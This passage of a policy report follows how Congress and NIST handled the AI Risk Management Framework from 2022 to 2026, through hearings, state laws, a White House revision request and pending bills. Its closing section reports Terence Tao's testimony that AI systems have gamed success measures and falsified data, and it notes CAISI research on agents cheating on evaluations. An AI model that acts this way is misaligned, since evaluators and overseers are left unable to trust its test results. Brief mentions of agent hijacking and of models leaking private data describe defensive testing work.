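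Valerie Foushee of North Carolina was the senior Democrat on Investigations and Oversight. Foushee (2023), in *Ranking Member Foushee Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management*, called for "clear, rigorous oversight" and wanted existing harms such as bias and disinformation to take priority over speculative ones such as the end of civilization. She accepted that the speculative risks were worth researching, but Bender dismissed them as a distraction. Both wanted these risks to get less attention, whereas Sherman had complained a year earlier that nobody was working on them.

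Stevens (2023), in *Ranking Member Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management*, focused most closely on the framework itself. She said, "It's very hard to regulate what you can't measure," and hoped more major AI companies would adopt the framework as a baseline. She asked how NIST planned to promote it and when there would be profiles for different sectors.

The parties were closer than their warnings suggest. Lucas and Lofgren both praised NIST, accepted that some regulation might be right, and worried about losing the American lead. They differed on whether rules were probable or merely possible, and on how risky it was to wait. These differences had come out mainly in questions to witnesses in 2022, but in 2023 the leaders put them in their opening statements.

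Republican language later changed too. In January 2026 Obernolte, then chair of the Research and Technology Subcommittee, told its members that it was critical for Congress to enact "an appropriate federal framework" for AI (*Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*). Kratsios was the witness again, this time as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Obernolte was now asking Congress to pass a law, though a federal framework need not be strict and he also wanted it to protect American leadership.

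### When a voluntary promise can be enforced

Crenshaw argued in 2022 that even voluntary guidelines can be enforced to some extent. If a company says it is following a guideline but isn't, he told Gonzalez, "there is some teeth there", because agencies can act against the company. He did not name an agency, but the most obvious is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

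Suppose a company advertises that it tests every release of its hiring software for bias, as the framework recommends, and an employer buys the software partly for that reason. If the company never ran the tests, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive, even though following NIST's guidance is voluntary.

This kind of enforcement has two weaknesses. It applies only to companies that make a claim, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to say nothing about the framework. The claim also has to be specific enough to be false. Because NIST lets users select from the framework, a company that has done very little could still say it "uses" the framework. A statement such as "we compare error rates for men and women before each release" would be much easier to check.

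### Who uses the framework, and what changes

Tabassi told the 2023 hearing that the framework had been "exceptionally well-received" and that public and private bodies in the United States and abroad were adopting it or incorporating it into their practices. Stevens said it was already helping organizations. Neither gave figures. Tabassi represented the agency that wrote the framework, and Stevens had supported the project from the start.

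The most direct evidence from 2023 came from the Senate. In April, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to technology companies to ask how they were adopting the framework. Hickenlooper says in *Senate Hearing on the Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript published by Tech Policy Press, that the responses showed how the framework was helping companies build accountability, transparency and fairness into their products.

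The companies' replies to the two senators are better evidence than a general impression, but they are self-reported. The companies had reason to describe their work favorably, and the senators did not audit them. Because the senators chose which companies to write to, the replies also do not indicate how many hospitals, banks or small software firms use the framework.

"Adoption" can also mean different things. One company might match its existing policies to NIST's headings and change nothing. Another might do the same exercise, discover that nobody had tested its fraud detector on older customers, and delay the product. Both would count as users, so even a reliable count would not show that the framework made AI safer.

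Better evidence would come from tracking particular decisions. For example, researchers could compare a lender's error rates across groups before and after it began using the framework, and do the same for similar lenders that did not use it. The comparison group matters because companies that volunteer to use the framework are probably more careful to begin with. None of the statements from Tabassi, Stevens or Hickenlooper included such a comparison, so by October 2023 Congress had evidence of interest in the framework and some reported use, but little evidence of its effects.

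In his testimony, Watney gave an example of how a voluntary system can put pressure on companies. NIST tests facial recognition products and publishes the results so that buyers can compare them. Watney said the public ranking encourages companies to perform better, and he wanted something similar for bias and inaccuracy in AI models. The House Science Committee called the facial recognition test a "gold standard" in its charter, and noted that evaluations of generative AI lacked standardization. The AI framework provides no such ranking, so a buyer who hears that two vendors follow it learns almost nothing about which product works better.

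### State laws that reward following the framework

Some states have since created the kind of incentive Lucas asked about. A company that follows NIST's guidance may be in a stronger legal position if the state sues it, though these states do not require companies to follow the guidance.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The state's attorney general enforces the act. A company can defend itself by showing that it discovered the violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized risk management framework. Tabassi's working group was helping to write that profile in 2023, and NIST published it in 2024.

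Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, required organizations using AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs and loans, to run a risk management program. It made NIST's framework one of the benchmarks for judging whether the program was reasonable. A company that found and fixed a violation could also cite compliance with the framework as part of its defense. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and lawmakers kept debating changes to it, so the 2024 text may be out of date.

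Provisions like these give a company a reason to use the framework even if its customers never ask about it. They also give it a reason to produce documents for a future court case, which may or may not improve the product. Courts could have difficulty deciding who qualifies, because NIST's guidance has no pass mark. A judge in Texas may have to decide how much of the guidance a company must follow to substantially comply.

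## How the framework can be changed or given legal force

Colorado's 2024 law used the latest version of NIST's framework as its benchmark, so NIST could change what the state expected of companies without a vote in Colorado or in Congress. NIST's director has a standing duty to update the framework, and the White House can tell the director what to change. Congress can require federal agencies to follow standards based on the framework, or assign NIST new work and fund it.

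### The White House's request for a revision

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, has more than 90 recommendations, over 25 of which name NIST. One is to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee. Although this is formally a recommendation, NIST describes it as a task in a notice above the online copy of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

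The table lists the passages of version 1.0 that come closest to the three subjects.

| Subject | Related text in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | A category under the govern function asks organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks. One of its outcomes is that a diverse team informs decisions. An outcome under map asks for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. |
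| Climate change | An outcome under measure is to assess and document the environmental impact of training and managing AI models. NIST also counts damage to the environment and the planet among AI's possible harms. |
| Misinformation | Little or nothing. NIST deals with the subject mainly in the generative AI profile it published in 2024. |

The workforce category is the clearest target. But its second outcome covers who is responsible for overseeing a system that people and software operate together, which is unrelated to diversity. Deleting the whole category would remove that outcome too, so NIST would probably have to reword the heading or move the outcome elsewhere.

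The other changes depend on how literally NIST reads the request. The executive summary of version 1.0 contains none of the three phrases, though it warns of "inequitable" outcomes and defines sustainability partly in environmental terms. NIST could keep this language if it reads the request narrowly, but if it reads it broadly, it might remove the advice to document how much energy a model uses. Many companies would want that information for cost reasons.

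The 2020 Act requires NIST to establish common definitions for fairness, bias and ethics, so the agency can't drop those subjects at the White House's request. It could still change the definitions. For example, version 1.0 connects fairness to both equality and equity, and a revised version might mention only equality.

### What members asked Kratsios

The subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios about the plan on 14 January 2026. His office had led its drafting and was overseeing its implementation. Questions in the House Science Committee's hearing charter (2026) included how Congress could support the plan and what other legislation would complement it.

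In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), the framework came up in one question. Brian Babin of Texas, the Republican who by then chaired the full committee, told Kratsios that the plan recommended revising the framework "to remove bias and discrimination". He asked how this would keep government guidance neutral and consistent with American values.

Babin's description differs from the plan's wording. He may have meant bias in the government's own text, since he then asked about neutrality. If he meant removing the subject of bias from the framework, the change would conflict with the Act his committee had led through the House.

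Kratsios did not correct him and said the plan recommended "just that". He said that putting "political rhetoric" into NIST's work devalued it, and that he wanted to "depoliticize NIST as much as possible" so that it could focus on metrology, the science of measurement. He did not say which passages he considered political or when NIST would finish, and Babin moved on to the electricity grid.

Kratsios's argument has some merit. How far a company should try to diversify its workforce is a political question in the United States, and NIST's expertise is in measurement. But the advice also has a practical purpose, since a team with varied backgrounds may be more likely to notice that a system fails for people unlike its designers. A White House list of subjects to delete also seems unlikely to take politics out of the document, because the next president could ask NIST to put them back.

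The process also differed from the one Lucas had praised in 2023 as "bottom-up". The administration drew on more than 10,000 public comments for the plan, but they concerned AI policy in general. No member asked whether NIST would publish a draft of the revision for comment, as it had twice before releasing version 1.0.

Democrats were more concerned about whether NIST could do its work. Stevens said the fiscal year 2026 budget cut the agency's funding by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs from its laboratory programs. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said NIST had fired more than 400 employees, and asked why. Kratsios said he was not familiar with those firings, but defended the administration's reviews of how agencies were organized. He had told Babin earlier that the administration was keeping its proposed funding for AI research steady while it looked for savings elsewhere.

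When Subramanyam asked what the government should do about AI's risks, Kratsios said NIST had an important role in working out how to evaluate models, so that people could trust the ones they used. Tabassi had told members something similar in 2022 and 2023. The administration seems to want NIST to do more of the measurement research that version 1.0 left for later, so the loss of staff matters more than the deletion of a few references.

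### A slow revision and a new vocabulary

In its slides of March 2026, NIST listed the revised framework as future work. In August its website still listed the revision as in progress, with no date. By then more than a year had passed since the plan, whereas NIST had written version 1.0 from scratch in eighteen months. Deleting references should not take that long, so the agency may be planning a larger revision or may have had too few staff. It is unclear whether NIST finished the revision in the autumn.

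NIST's drafts of October and November 2026 use "super intelligence" where earlier drafts said "AI". The change follows President Trump's executive order of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which told departments and agencies to replace the old term. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some agencies were still saying "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

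The new wording refers to the same technology as the old. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but under the order an agency would also use the term for a program that scores loan applications. A bank's compliance officer could easily assume that guidance on "super intelligence" did not cover such a program. The 2020 Act still uses the old term, and state laws and contracts refer to the framework by its original name, so NIST would have to make clear that a renamed version was the same document.

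### Requiring federal agencies to use it

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 8819 in 2026 with Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Beyer, who had asked in 2022 how long the framework could stay voluntary. Beyer called the bill "a natural starting point", according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*. The bill would apply to federal agencies and to contractors operating AI on their behalf. Private companies could otherwise still choose whether to use the framework.

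The official purpose of the bill is to require agencies to "use" the framework, but the mechanism in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026) is less direct:

1. NIST's director consults the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, and writes standards and guidelines for their AI systems. These include minimum requirements.
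2. The director decides when a standard is ready for widespread adoption by agencies.
3. The director submits it to the Secretary of Commerce, who issues it under 40 U.S.C. 11331. The Secretary already uses this law to make NIST's information security standards binding on agencies.

The binding text would therefore be a new set of standards, which NIST would have to keep consistent with the framework where practicable. The House's bipartisan task force on AI, which Obernolte and Lieu led, gave the reason for this extra step in its December 2024 report. It judged that the framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and "is not a standards document". An order to comply with version 1.0 would be nearly impossible to enforce because so much of the framework is optional.

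Suppose an agency hires a contractor to run software that flags suspicious disability claims. Under version 1.0, the agency could choose whether and how to test the software for bias. Under the bill, NIST could write a minimum requirement to compare the rate of false accusations across age groups before use and every year afterwards. Once the Secretary had made this requirement binding, an auditor could check whether the agency had met it. The bill calls for standards that allow this kind of checking, called conformity assessment.

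Lieu's bill goes further than the task force, which recommended that Congress support more voluntary guidance for agencies, such as a profile of the framework for particular federal systems. The bill includes guidelines on profiles but adds the minimum requirements. It also requires NIST to evaluate how well its standards work in practice, which the 2020 Act did not.

The bill's main weakness is that it sets no deadline for writing the standards or for deciding that they are ready, so a director who was short of staff or unwilling could leave agencies without standards to follow. The only firm deadline is for a report to the full committee and its Senate counterpart, due 90 days after NIST analyzes the gaps in existing standards for testing AI that agencies buy. NIST would have to do that analysis only if Congress funded it. The bill also exempts national security systems from the standards,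 which leaves out some of the government's most dangerous uses of AI.

The bill would also make the White House's revision more important. It defines the framework as version 1.0 "or any successor document", which is sensible, since Congress would not want to tie agencies to a text from 2023. But NIST would then base its minimum requirements on the revised text. If the revision weakened the advice on fairness, agencies' duties could weaken too, without a vote in Congress.

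Lieu introduced an earlier version, H.R. 6936, in January 2024, but it expired at the end of that Congress. The House referred the new bill to the full committee, but it was not among the bills that Roll Call reported the committee approving in June 2026. Lofgren had suggested in that committee in 2023 that rules for agencies and contractors could create demand for risk management.

Agencies can manage the risks of their AI without waiting for Lieu's bill. Kratsios told the January hearing about an April 2025 OMB memo that guides agencies on protecting privacy and civil rights when they adopt AI. A later administration could replace that memo without asking Congress. If Lieu's bill became law, removing the duties it creates would require a new law.

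### Putting CAISI into law

The full committee made more progress on legislation about NIST's own duties. On 25 June 2026 it voted unanimously to advance a bill by Obernolte that would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

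CAISI evaluates AI models, including for their potential use in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological weapons. It has also built a simulated office network to test whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the NIST slides, CAISI's agreements with the developers of the most capable models give it privileged access to models before and after release.

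Obernolte had said at the January hearing that he wanted a law because it was "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency for work that needed continuity. The Biden administration had created an AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration had turned it into CAISI, which did many of the same things. He also described model evaluation as a toolbox for the regulators of particular industries, who would otherwise each have to invent their own tests. Kratsios called the center very important and wanted it to concentrate on standards, but he did not directly say whether Congress should write it into law.

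The framework is as exposed to a change of administration as CAISI is. The law already requires the framework to exist but does not set most of its wording. A statute for CAISI would likewise protect the center's existence without deciding which models it tested or what it concluded.

Funding was the difficult issue. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2026, and Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Babin also supported an increase but did not want it to endanger the bill, and he promised to work on the amount later.

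Over six years, the totals would be $120 million and $600 million. The 2020 Act authorized slightly less than $100 million for all of NIST's AI work in 2025. Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. For the same reason, he withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee agreed easily that the center should be permanent but put off deciding how much it should be able to do.

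### Voluntary programs for models and flaws

At the same markup, the committee approved a pilot program in which NIST would develop voluntary resources for documenting AI models. Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, had described a similar bill to Kratsios in January. She and Obernolte wanted a standard format, which she compared to nutrition labels, for the information buyers need to judge a model's safety, performance and risks.

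A standard format would make companies' reports easier to compare, as Singh wanted in 2022. A hospital could put two vendors' reports side by side and see that only one had tested its model on older patients. But companies with poor results could still decline to fill in the form.

Kratsios was noncommittal about McBride's bill. He thought people paid too much attention to evaluating a few frontier models, when most companies would use smaller ones adapted to finance, health or farming. He said NIST's most valuable contribution would be a science of measurement that anyone could apply to such a model. That would help most of the framework's users more than CAISI's tests for weapons risks, which are of little use to a lender checking its software for bias.

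Another bill from the markup would have NIST set up a voluntary program to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws. For instance, a researcher who found that a certain kind of request made a customer service model reveal private data could report it, so that other companies using the model could check their own systems. The framework asks organizations to monitor the systems they use, but each sees only its own failures. A shared record would give them more problems to look for, if companies were willing to report embarrassing ones.

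The committee also voted to have NIST improve the measurement of data centers' energy and water use. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned an amendment to help NIST understand the effects on nearby communities. She did not offer it, and said the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she did. Babin replied that he encouraged robust debate, but that members should not assume the committee would take up an idea just because they offered it as an amendment. The committee was asking NIST for better data on AI's resource use while the White House wanted references to climate change removed from the framework. The two requests are compatible, but NIST may have to be careful about how it describes the results.

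### The frontier AI bills

Companies would not have to take part in the programs for documentation and flaws. The frontier AI bills pending in December 2026 go much further. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described one of them, the FRONTIER Act, as a proposal for transparency reports and audits of frontier developers. The act came out of a broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would also write CAISI into law and override many state AI laws.

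Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the new version and two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

These bills cover far fewer companies than the framework does. A regulator for frontier models could stop a developer from releasing a system that helps people make biological weapons, but it probably wouldn't cover a landlord who uses a simple program to screen tenants. For uses like that, the framework would remain the main federal guidance unless Congress or another agency wrote something more specific.

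### The hearing of December 2026

The subcommittee held another hearing on AI on 1 December 2026, titled "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). The witnesses were Gevorg Grigoryan of Generate:Biomedicines, Donald Overton Jr. of A11yVets, Olivia Gámez Holzhaus of Rhodium Scientific, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. None was from NIST, and the hearing was about AI's benefits, so if the framework came up at all, it was probably in a member's question.

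Tao (2026), in *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao*, asked for "strenuous testing and regulation of new models" and for the government to use the expertise of federal science laboratories, though he did not mention NIST or the framework. He said AI was excellent at tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as mathematical problems. He warned that systems had gamed the measures of their success on messier tasks and had even falsified data. He said tests good enough to catch human fraud or error might be "grossly inadequate" for a highly capable model.

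Version 1.0 warns that people can game a metric, whereas Tao was worried that the system being tested might do so. CAISI had already published research on AI agents that cheat on standardized evaluations, so NIST was at least studying the problem. If NIST can't solve it, a company could follow the framework's advice to test a system and still get a false result.
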